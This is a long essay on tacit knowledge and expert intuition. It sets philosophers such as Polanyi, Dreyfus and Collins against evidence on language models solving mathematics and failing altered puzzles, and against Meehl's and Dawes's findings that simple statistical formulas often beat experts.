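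The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thinks the success of this approach has led his field to neglect knowledge that people can put into words. In an essay for Communications of the ACM, he agrees that learning from labelled data was right for tasks such as recognising faces, where nobody has a usable theory. But he says researchers then used the same method where good theories existed, and in one case trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, whose rules are simple. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to be told the company's procedures and insists on working them out by watching. He also thinks it can be dangerous, and cites a commercial melanoma detector that could be misled by surgical ink beside a harmless mole. A doctor could have warned against this mistake in a sentence.

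Since Kambhampati wrote, people have become able to instruct language models in plain English, which addresses part of his complaint. A hospital would still waste its data by training a model to rediscover that very low blood pressure is dangerous. A better reason to learn from examples is to find what the written rules leave out.

### Tacit knowledge inside a language model

A network can give the right answers without having learned what its developers hoped. One that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might rely on the shape of the ears or on the pupils, and its answers on ordinary pictures may not reveal which. In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies defined tacit knowledge by what happens inside the system. On his account, a system tacitly knows a rule if it does not store the rule explicitly but has an inner structure, corresponding to the rule, that produces the behaviour. Davies denied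 that neural networks of the usual kind could meet this standard, but *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) argues that language models can.

Davies set three conditions. The first, semantic description, is that the system's inputs and outputs have a meaning, as sentences do. The second, causal systematicity, is the most demanding and requires a single inner mechanism to handle all the inputs that depend on the same fact. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" should both lead to "Paris" through a common mechanism rather than through two separately memorised sentences. The third, syntactic structure, is that those inputs share some property that sends them to that mechanism.

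Davies thought that networks failed this last condition because they represent a word slightly differently in each context, so that "coffee" in "drinking coffee" does not match "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". Budding relaxes the requirement. Language models turn words into long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough for a model to process related inputs the same way.

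As evidence, she cites experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They changed some of its weights so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave the new answer even when the prompt was worded differently, while its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. If it had memorised each sentence separately, the edit should have changed only one.

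Budding is cautious about this result. Some edits failed to carry over to other wordings, and some affected unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the fact may not be stored where Meng's team thought it was. Budding still calls the evidence preliminary in her thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?*, completed in November 2025.

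Davies's sense of "tacit" also differs from Polanyi's. GPT-J can output the Eiffel Tower's location in words. Its knowledge is tacit only in that nobody can read it off the weights, whereas the nurse cannot put hers into words. Budding's argument therefore makes it plausible that a network can hold knowledge in a form other than explicit rules, but it does not show that any network has acquired the nurse's skill. The same method might help to test whether one has. Researchers could train a model to predict deterioration, alter one of its inner mechanisms, and check whether its predictions change for every patient of a certain kind.

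### Games and mathematics

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining enormous numbers of positions and scoring them with a formula that people had largely designed. Nobody managed to write a good enough formula for Go, where strong players often choose a move because it looks right. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, learned which moves looked promising from human games and which positions tended to lead to wins from games against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself.

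DeepMind also tested AlphaGo Zero's network without any search, playing the move it rated highest. It scored 3,055 on DeepMind's rating scale, not far below the version of AlphaGo that had used search to beat the European champion. This result is close to what Simon described in rapid chess. With search, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185, so looking ahead added far more than Simon thought it did for a grandmaster.

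Go has fixed rules and a board that both players can see, and a program can play itself millions of times. Research mathematics is much less structured, and AI systems now do it well. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so the model did not succeed by copying their intuition. It spent most of its recorded reasoning looking for a counterexample, moving quickly through ideas from many fields and becoming methodical once it reached the one that worked.

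The Jacobian conjecture was disproved in July. The conjecture is, roughly, that any polynomial map that passes a simple test of being reversible near every point must be reversible as a whole. Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional map, found with the AI system Claude Fable, that passes the test but sends three different starting points to the same destination (Fortune, 2026). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

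In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Tao explained why the map looks like a miracle. For a general map of this size to pass the test, about 1,300 equations have to hold at once, but its three polynomials have only 120 adjustable coefficients each. Tao concluded that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

That rules out one explanation, but it doesn't establish that Fable had an intuition. Mathematicians have since explained the example geometrically. It comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, where three different pairs can give the same product. Fable may have recognised that this structure was promising, or it may have reasoned its way there or tried many related constructions. In a July forum post, *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, SonOfLilit complained that nobody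 had published the model's chain of thought.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a second system that reached much the same idea for the Erdős problem. A group of AI agents worked without internet access through 15 rounds of exploration, carrying partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. This process probably fits Simon's view that people solve problems by searching, and that recognition tells them where a search is worth making.

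Some successes look more immediate. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem on which the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had spent considerable time. But a first attempt can still involve a lot of reasoning.

Tao warns that companies tend to announce their successes but not their failures. He therefore gives more weight to First Proof, a controlled test with ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Between them, four AI systems using models available in late May produced acceptable proofs for seven of the problems. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers addressing 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Luck cannot explain results on that scale. The models have learned to tell promising approaches from hopeless ones well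 enough to do research, whether or not this is called intuition.

It is less clear how much of this ability the models took from people, since they had learned from a vast amount of human mathematics, including the theories that guide mathematicians in choosing what to try. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an experiment proposed by Peter Sarnak, which he calls the "AlphaZero Test". A system would receive the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, a deep result in number theory, and have to decide whether it is true without outside data or theory. A success would suggest that a machine can develop mathematical judgement for itself, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. A system that failed might still have good judgement, but that judgement would depend on what mathematicians had already worked out.

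Weak hunches also do unusually little harm in mathematics. A system can try a thousand bad ideas and keep the one that leads to a valid proof, so we cannot tell from its success how often its first impressions were right. A nurse who acted on that many wrong hunches would repeatedly call doctors to patients who did not need them.

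## The view that some tacit knowledge cannot be separated from a body or a community

Decades before Simon compared intuition with recognising a friend, Polanyi wrote that we can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot tell how we do it. Simon considered this an ordinary process that a computer could copy, but Polanyi thought it involved a kind of knowledge that nobody could ever make fully explicit. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the sociologist Harry Collins later argued that machines would lack what people get from having a body or from living in a society.

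### Attending from clues to a whole

Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, describes someone using a stick to feel her way in the dark. At first she notices jerks against her palm. With practice she stops attending to the jerks and feels the ground at the far end of the stick. In Polanyi's terms, she now has focal awareness of the ground and only subsidiary awareness of the jerks, because she attends *from* them *to* what they mean. He calls this tacit knowing, and he thinks perception, physical skill and scientific discovery all work this way.

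Some subsidiary clues, such as the contraction of the eye muscles, are impossible to notice. Others are visible, but you probably wouldn't guess that they help you see. If you look at your finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper and move the finger back and forth, it seems to swell as it comes closer, because the paper hides the surroundings that normally keep its apparent size steady.

Attending to the clues that a skill relies on interrupts the skill. A pianist who concentrates on her fingers can become unable to play, and a word loses its meaning if you repeat it while thinking about your tongue and lips. Polanyi explained this in a 1962 article by arguing that we cannot rely on something as a clue to something else while also knowing it in itself. If he is right, a nurse who has to justify her worry must look at a patient's pallor and restlessness separately, and they then stop looking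 like signs of anything. He allowed that the loss is rarely complete, and that switching between the parts and the whole can deepen a person's understanding.

Polanyi also cited experiments on perception without awareness. Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they could not identify which syllables preceded shocks. Hefferline and colleagues found that muscle twitches too slight to feel could serve as a warning in the same way. Polanyi considered the dispute over the syllables settled by 1960, but Shanks's objection to later work also applies here, because an imperfect test of awareness can make conscious knowledge look unconscious. Polanyi said he would not have relied so much on these experiments without his other evidence,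 and the pinhole and pianist examples do not depend on them.

Polanyi's argument is about the limits of a person's attention, which do not apply to a camera. A camera can record a pianist's fingers without stopping her from playing. Polanyi would reply that the recording leaves out what the movements mean to her, just as a physiologist who had mapped everything in a man's eyes and brain still would not see what the man sees. He refused to credit a machine with thought or feeling, however perfectly it reproduced a person's outward actions. But this does not rule out a machine that reproduces those actions, and a system that flagged the right patients would be useful even if their illness had no meaning for it.

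### Rules for applying rules

Polanyi explains that a cyclist can correct a lean by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the lean. Nobody learns to cycle by memorising this rule. He concludes that people can use explicit knowledge only if they understand and apply it tacitly, and so "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable."

Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein had made a similar point with a regress argument. Suppose a ward adopts the rule "Call a doctor if the patient is unusually pale." A new nurse asks how pale is unusual, so her manager adds a rule about comparing the patient's pallor with yesterday's and allowing for the light. The nurse then needs to know how much to allow for the light. If applying a rule always required another rule, nobody could apply one. People do apply rules, so at some point they must act correctly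 without consulting any.

This is a good argument against the idea that a handbook could contain everything a nurse knows, but it does not show that computers cannot follow rules. A program that raises an alarm when blood pressure falls below a limit needs no further rule for what "below" means. Its circuits carry out the comparison, and the regress ends there. The programmer's difficulty is instead with terms such as "unusually pale", which she does not know how to turn into a comparison.

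A learned model also avoids this regress, because it uses its weights to turn a patient's measurements into a risk score without reading a rule. Budding's account of tacit knowledge in language models relies on the same possibility.

Wittgenstein raised a related problem that does affect learned models. Any finite set of examples can be continued in more than one way. Two networks could make the same predictions for every patient in their training data and different predictions for the next one. The patient's outcome will show which network was right, but no outcome will show whether a remark was rude or a scientific paper was worth reading. The standard for those judgements is roughly what a competent member of the community would say. People also learn from finitely many examples, but they share many reactions and habits with their teachers. A machine might not, and so might generalise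 differently.

### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described five stages of acquiring a skill. A novice driver follows simple rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver chooses a goal, such as saving time, decides what to pay attention to and feels responsible for the result. A proficient driver senses at once that she is taking a bend too fast but still has to decide what to do. An expert eases off the accelerator without deliberating.

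On this account, the expert has stopped using the novice's rules, rather than learning them so well that she applies them unconsciously. If an engineer presses her for rules, she can only go back to the ones she learned as a beginner, and a program built from them will perform like a beginner. Benner applied the five stages to nursing.

The brothers relied mostly on how skilled people describe their experience. They also reported a small test in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, added numbers read out at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The result suggests he was not calculating his moves, but Simon's theory of recognition explains it equally well.

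Dreyfus's argument about relevance, from *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), is more distinctive. Any situation involves countless facts, but only a few matter. A computer that stores facts explicitly needs rules for selecting the relevant ones. The right rules depend on the situation, but the computer can't recognise the situation until it has selected the relevant facts. Dreyfus thought people avoid this circle because they never start from neutral facts. They have bodies, needs and things they are trying to do, so some features of a situation matter to them from the outset.

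*The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026) recounts Dreyfus's claim that computers could never drive cars because nobody could write the skill down as instructions. Driverless cars now navigate traffic. Dreyfus was probably right that nobody could write all the instructions, but engineers could train the cars on examples instead. By 1992 he accepted that his objection to explicit rules did not apply to neural networks, but he still doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had similar bodies and needs.

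A question that spread online in early 2026 illustrates his point. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on similar questions at different distances. At 100 metres, six of the seven preferred walking. Every model leaned more towards driving when the car was needed at the destination than it did for a trip to a coffee shop, but this difference was roughly the same at every distance, so a short distance could outweigh it. Adding up considerations in this way is sensible for weak cues such as pallor and restlessness, but wrong for a requirement that makes the distance irrelevant.

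*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 tasks with a hidden impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. These figures do not show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers selected tasks that had already defeated a model. A lack of knowledge may not explain the failures. When the researchers removed the misleading details and asked some of the models about the underlying fact, they often answered correctly. Adding brief instructions to the prompt also closed much of the gap.

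These results partly support Dreyfus, since the models had relevant facts and did not use them. But if picking out what matters required a body, a few lines of instruction should not have helped so much.

### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divides tacit knowledge according to why people have not put it into words.

**Relational tacit knowledge** is knowledge that people could state but do not, perhaps because they want to keep a secret or have not realised that it matters. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of an early gas laser. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame above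 the laser, which kept one of the wires as short as the laser needed. People could pass on the habit without understanding the reason, which became widely known only later.

Language models can sometimes help state such knowledge. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), researchers used language models to put teachers' tacit knowledge into words, then had GPT-4o use the results to respond to students' mistakes. In two of three versions of this method, its responses were better than the experts'.

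**Somatic tacit knowledge** depends on how human bodies and brains work. A cyclist cannot use the formula for balance because she cannot calculate and steer fast enough. A machine with faster circuits could use it, so Collins sees no barrier in principle. He treats the cyclist's body as a mechanism that science can describe.

**Collective tacit knowledge** belongs to a society, and individuals acquire it by taking part. Staying upright on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding in traffic also requires a sense of what other road users expect, which differs between cities and changes over time. Collins similarly contrasts a salute, which a soldier can repeat unchanged all day, with a greeting, which soon seems joking or hostile if someone repeats it exactly.

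Collins thinks only collective tacit knowledge resists capture by machines, because the group keeps revising what counts as correct and a system has to live in the group to keep up. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts that he made this objection to rule-based expert systems in 1990 and to deep learning in 2018. According to Lowney, Collins also predicted that computers would never drive to a destination in traffic. The success of driverless cars suggests that a machine can do much of what Collins calls collective without joining a society.

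Collins's evidence from science concerns something closer to taste. He sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked their standard method of detection and asked whether they would follow it up. A physics professor had written it, and one respondent called it professionally done, but the recipients chose not to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the citations stayed within a small group, and the style struck them as cranky.

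Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements through apprenticeship and conversation in small groups, which language models cannot join. But some of the physicists' reasons, such as the author's record and the pattern of citations, do leave written traces. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria from text, and they do not report asking one to judge the paper.

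### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

Collins and Simon Thorne, a computer scientist, tested models on the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to show a goat and lets her switch. She should switch, because her first box has a one-in-three chance of containing the car and the other unopened box has a two-in-three chance.

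In 2023 Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT about a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. A year or so later, models were getting this right. Collins and Thorne think that people had discussed the puzzle online in the meantime, or that developers had corrected the answer by hand. However, ChatGPT also correctly answered a version Collins invented, in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and he and Thorne admit that they do not know how.

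Collins and Thorne then wrote a new version, in which the few survivors of an apocalypse play the game. Survivors might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car they cannot fuel. A contestant who wants a goat should keep her first box, since it has a two-in-three chance of containing one. In late April 2025 they gave this prompt to 20 systems, including ChatGPT 4o and o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and a version of Claude they did not specify. All 20 recommended switching, and none considered that the prizes might have changed in value. Fourteen people also replied. Collins and Thorne kept ten of the replies, all of which raised the possibility of wanting a goat.

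The comparison was small and not quite even, though the contrast is striking. The researchers rejected two human replies for giving no explanation and two for disputing the standard solution. They had also just explained the ordinary puzzle to the human participants, who may have guessed that the apocalypse had been added for a reason. A contestant who still wants the car should switch, as some of the ten pointed out.

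Collins and Thorne also discuss "overshadowing", in which a model has learned so much text about one version of a problem that it overlooks a change to it. GPT-4o, when asked about a dead cat placed in a box with a nuclear isotope, put the chance of finding it alive at 50%, as if this were Schrödinger's thought experiment. Collins and Thorne accept that the apocalypse answers could be another example.

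They conclude that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people keep writing more of their knowledge down, so "the intelligence is in the humans". They do not deny that better designs and training help. They also predicted that models would handle the apocalypse prompt within a year or two, once discussion of it had reached their training data. Because both sides of the debate expect newer models to succeed on this prompt, such a success would tell us little, and new puzzles are a better test.

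### How later models handle altered puzzles

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the apocalypse prompt on newer models, but several groups have run similar tests. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on well-known puzzles that had been changed to make them trivial. On a subset of 64, every model did better when the same trivial problem was reworded so that it no longer resembled the famous one, which is good evidence of overshadowing. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found that 11 models did much worse than people on 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles, often because they repeated the solution to the original.

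*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) contains the problem most similar to the apocalypse prompt. A contestant wants one particular sheep, for which a billionaire will pay a fortune. The three doors hide that sheep, an ordinary sheep and a car, and the host cannot tell the sheep apart. He opens a door and reveals the ordinary sheep. He was certain to do this if the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, but had only a 50% chance of doing so if it hides the car. She is therefore twice as likely to have the valuable sheep as the car, and should not switch.

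Several models recommended switching. Avena and colleagues tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. On the 20 counterintuitive problems in the set, the models averaged 59%, and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking scored highest at 84%.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with 100 people on 30 riddles and altered versions of them. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday and there is no trick.

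| | Correct on original riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

The better a model had memorised a riddle, the worse it tended to do on the altered version, as overshadowing would predict. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could each complete 43% of the original riddles almost word for word, and Gemini still did very well on the altered ones, so remembering a famous answer evidently doesn't always mislead a model. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without extended reasoning, so the others might have done better with it.

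Newer models are very good at ordinary riddles. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), which includes GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, reports only three of 75 riddles that no model solved. These riddles were in their original form, so the result does not show whether the newest models still fall for altered ones.

Overshadowing is therefore real, and it still affected most of the leading models in mid-2026. But Collins and Thorne's broader claim, that models fail as soon as they meet new kinds of question, no longer holds, because AI systems have found counterexamples to the Erdős and Jacobian conjectures that nobody had written down before. Collins and Thorne allow an exception for "hypernormal" science, in which everyone agrees on the methods and progress consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematics may qualify, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. However, they do not all agree on which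 ideas are worth trying, and most believed the Erdős conjecture that a model disproved.

### Recording what experts sense over time

Yuan accepts much of what this tradition says about experts but thinks machines could learn part of what experts sense. She argues that experienced people notice tension or a loss of coherence before any formal indicator shows it. For example, a design director may feel that a project is losing coherence while it is still on schedule, or a manager may notice that a team's communication has become mechanical. The significance of a hesitation in a meeting depends on what came before and whether it keeps happening, so Yuan thinks an AI system that sees only isolated conversations will miss it.

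Yuan therefore proposes recording such signals over months or years. A system would collect experts' notes and annotations, along with documents and records of how people work together. It would look for recurring patterns and suggest what they might mean, and experts would confirm, reject or reinterpret its suggestions. She wants the system to present these suggestions as hypotheses, because some apparent signals will be noise, and she warns that rigid categories could distort the judgement they are supposed to capture. She also discusses the risks of surveillance and dependence.

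This is a vision paper with no experiments, and Yuan does not claim that current systems can do what she describes. Her central claim about experts also needs testing. A director who remembers sensing trouble before a project failed may have forgotten the times she sensed trouble and nothing happened. Dated records of her impressions would solve that problem if someone compared them with the outcome of every project. But Yuan suggests validating a detected signal by checking whether it matches a pattern that experts recognise, and a system could pass that test by reproducing the experts' false alarms.

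### Whether neural networks share the structure of tacit knowing

Lowney, a philosopher who draws on Polanyi, thinks Dreyfus and Collins were mistaken to defend human uniqueness by naming things machines would never do. He argues that neural networks have much the same structure as tacit knowing. A network combines many inputs into an output with a meaning that none of them has alone, much as a person recognizes a face by combining many clues. Training adjusts the network's connections through repeated correction, as practice improves a martial artist's punch. Lowney also compares the difficulty of interpreting the network's intermediate layers to our inability to specify the clues we rely on.

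Lowney also argues that a machine might acquire a human skill without anybody having made that skill explicit. Collins holds that the machine's success would show the skill had been explicable all along, because engineers could describe how the machine works. Lowney replies that a description of the parts can leave out what they do together. For example, a complete physical description of a steam engine would not show whether it was working or broken, since that depends on what the engine is for. His argument fits the distinction between a model learning a skill and someone stating that skill as rules.

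The comparison with tacit knowing is rather loose, however. A simple weighted sum also combines many inputs into one result, and few people would say that it knows anything tacitly. Clues also become hard to specify in different ways. Polanyi's pianist cannot examine her finger movements without disturbing her playing, but researchers can copy a network's internal activity while it runs without changing its output. They may struggle to understand what they have copied, but they can keep studying it, or alter one part and see what happens.

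Lowney thinks that living beings dwell in their clues, in Polanyi's phrase, and that things matter to them, whereas machines so far only model this. He does not claim that present networks know things as people do, and he agrees with Collins that computers cannot yet do everything people do with collective tacit knowledge. He leaves open whether a machine could one day become conscious, but adds that experience matters, as do the differences between silicon and living tissue.

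## The view that explicit statistics do better than intuition

Polanyi, Dreyfus and Collins disagreed with Simon about whether a machine could have what experts have, but all four assumed that experts have something valuable. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked how well experts predict. His book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of turning information about a person into a forecast. In clinical prediction, someone considers the information and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, also called mechanical or actuarial prediction, a clerk or a computer applies a formula that always gives the same answer for the same facts. An expert may have gathered those facts in either case, so the comparison is about how best to combine them.

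According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, Meehl's book made whether statistical formulas predict better than clinicians a central question in applied psychology. Meehl found about 20 studies, mostly of clinical psychologists, who had tried to predict outcomes such as academic success, reoffending and violence. Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the formulas used only part of the clinicians' information but were more accurate in almost every study. Meehl thought one reason was that clinicians discussing an individual case consistently ignored the base rate.

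*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians. By Kahneman and Klein's count, mechanical methods did better in 63 of the studies and clinicians in eight, with no difference in the other 65. The formulas had some of their largest advantages in predicting college grades, throat infections, job turnover and suicide attempts. Meehl wrote in a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than 5% of the studies favoured the clinician. Eight out of 136 is nearly 6%, slightly above his figure but still a small share.

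These figures show that formulas rarely do worse than clinicians, which is a weaker claim than that they usually do better. Clinicians did about as well in nearly half the studies. A hospital might still choose the formula in those cases because it is cheaper and anyone can check it.

### Why crude formulas work

The formulas in Meehl's comparisons were mostly "proper" linear models, which are weighted sums whose weights a statistician has chosen to best fit past outcomes. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that formulas with much cruder weights can also beat experts.

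One of Dawes's examples came from his own psychology department at the University of Oregon. An admissions committee had rated applicants for graduate study, and the faculty later rated how well the students had turned out. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A proper formula, with weights based on students' results, combined each applicant's test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of his or her college. Its correlation with the faculty ratings was 0.38 for students whose results had not been used to set the weights. Dawes then put the three measures on a common scale and added them without fitting any weights, which gave a correlation of 0.48. The committee's figure is uncertain because it rests on just 23 students, but Dawes found a similar pattern elsewhere.

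He and Bernard Corrigan also tried random weights. They gave each weight the right direction, so that better grades always raised the forecast, but chose its size at random. They generated 10,000 such formulas for each task. The table gives the average correlation with the true outcome in four tasks. The "model of the judge" is a formula that imitates a judge's own predictions.

| What people tried to predict | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Proper formula on new cases |
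|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every task, and beat the proper formula in all but the psychiatric one, which had by far the most data (861 patients). A statistician who looks for the best weights in a small number of cases will partly fit them to chance. Dawes suggests having at least 15 or 20 cases for each fact in the formula before trusting fitted weights over equal ones. The nurse who learned her weights for 20 signs from only 25 deteriorating patients would have done better by counting the signs equally, provided she knew whether each one indicated a higher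 or lower risk.

Exact weights also matter less than one might expect. Suppose two facts are unrelated and measured on the same scale. If one formula counts the first fact double and another counts the second double, their forecasts still have a correlation of 0.80.

Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's example of a formula that predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex. In another group, of 27 people, the difference had a correlation of 0.40 with self-rated happiness. The samples are small, but they show that a useful formula may need only two inputs.

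A person still has to choose what to count, such as sex and arguments. Dawes believed that people's skill lies in this choice, and that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add." He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors scored features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rated how severe the disease was overall. The overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the feature scores did predict survival. Polanyi thought that an expert grasps a whole whose meaning the parts do not have on their own, but here the doctors' scores for the parts were more useful for predicting survival than their judgment of the whole.

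Even the best of the 29 clinicians in the psychiatric study did not beat the proper formula, and only five beat equal weights. This counts against the objection, which Dawes often heard, that he must have used poor judges. Loan officers came closer to matching a statistical rule. Robert Libby asked 43 of them to pick the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt within three years, and on average they classified 74% of the firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone could have classified 80% correctly, and only nine of the officers beat that.

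A university dean had a different complaint about the admissions formula. Its correlation with later success was about 0.4 and the committee's was about 0.2, but the dean said that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the dean was assuming someone could predict the rest of the variation in students' success. Much of what happens to a 20-year-old student over the following years may depend on chance, in which case intuition could not predict what the formula misses either.

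Dawes found no study in which clinical judgement did better than statistics when both used the same codable information. That condition matters for the nurse because she can also look at the patient. The results are strong evidence that she should not combine a chart's numbers in her head, but much weaker evidence about what she notices at the bedside.

### The lens model

Psychologists have a way of separating these parts of a judgement. Egon Brunswik compared judgement to looking through a lens. The nurse cannot see whether a patient will deteriorate tomorrow, so she has to judge it through cues such as his pulse and colour. A researcher can fit one linear formula that predicts the outcome from the cues, and another that predicts the nurse's judgements from the same cues. The lens model equation, which dates from 1964, then breaks down her accuracy as follows:

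achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- **Achievement** is the correlation between her judgements and what actually happens.
- **Re** is the predictability of the environment, meaning how closely the best linear formula tracks the outcome.
- **Rs** is her consistency, meaning how closely a linear formula can reproduce her judgements.
- **G** is the correlation between the forecasts of the two formulas. It is close to 1 if she gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
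- **C** is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. If patients whom she rates as sicker than her own formula would predict also turn out sicker than the outcome formula would predict, C is positive.

The two square roots measure how much each formula leaves unexplained. If the cues predicted the outcome perfectly, Re would be 1 and C would add nothing.

Suppose a nurse has a G of 0.95, a consistency (Rs) of 0.8 and a C of 0.1, and works where Re is 0.6. The first part of her achievement is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.456, and the second is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048, for a total of about 0.50. The formula that imitates her is perfectly consistent, so Rs becomes 1 and the second part becomes zero. Its achievement is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, which is higher than hers.

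The formula can be more accurate than she is even though it learned only from her judgements, not from what happened to the patients. She might rate a patient 3 out of 4 in the morning and 2 in the afternoon because she is tired or has just left someone much sicker. Such variation has nothing to do with the patient, so it makes her less accurate. A formula fitted to hundreds of her judgements averages most of it out and keeps her usual way of weighing the cues. It also loses whatever she knows that is not in the formula, but in this example her C would have to be about 0.24 for that loss to cancel the gain.

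Lewis Goldberg found that 26 of the 29 clinicians in the psychiatric study did worse than the formulas that imitated them. A model trained on an expert's judgements may therefore copy her systematic mistakes but leave out many of her random ones.

A model of a judge can do well without having captured anything subtle. In Dawes's table, random weights did about as well as the models of the judges in two tasks and clearly better in the other two. The models evidently gained from being consistent and from counting each fact in the right direction, not from the particular weights they took from the judges.

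### How much the formulas miss

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens model results from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. Mean achievement was 0.55, and they estimated that models of the judges would have reached 0.64. The mean of C was only 0.05, which may be a little low because they set C to zero where a paper did not report it. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013), cite an average C of 0.08 and leave C out of their own analysis because they consider it so small.

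Across 31 studies in which judges received no feedback, Kaufmann and colleagues estimated the advantage of models of the judges over the judges themselves at 0.07, or 0.23 after correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the studies. The larger figure is too high because it compares the models' corrected score (0.62) with the judges' uncorrected score (0.39). With the judges' corrected score of 0.45, the advantage would be 0.17. In business tasks, the models did slightly worse than the people they imitated before the scores were corrected.

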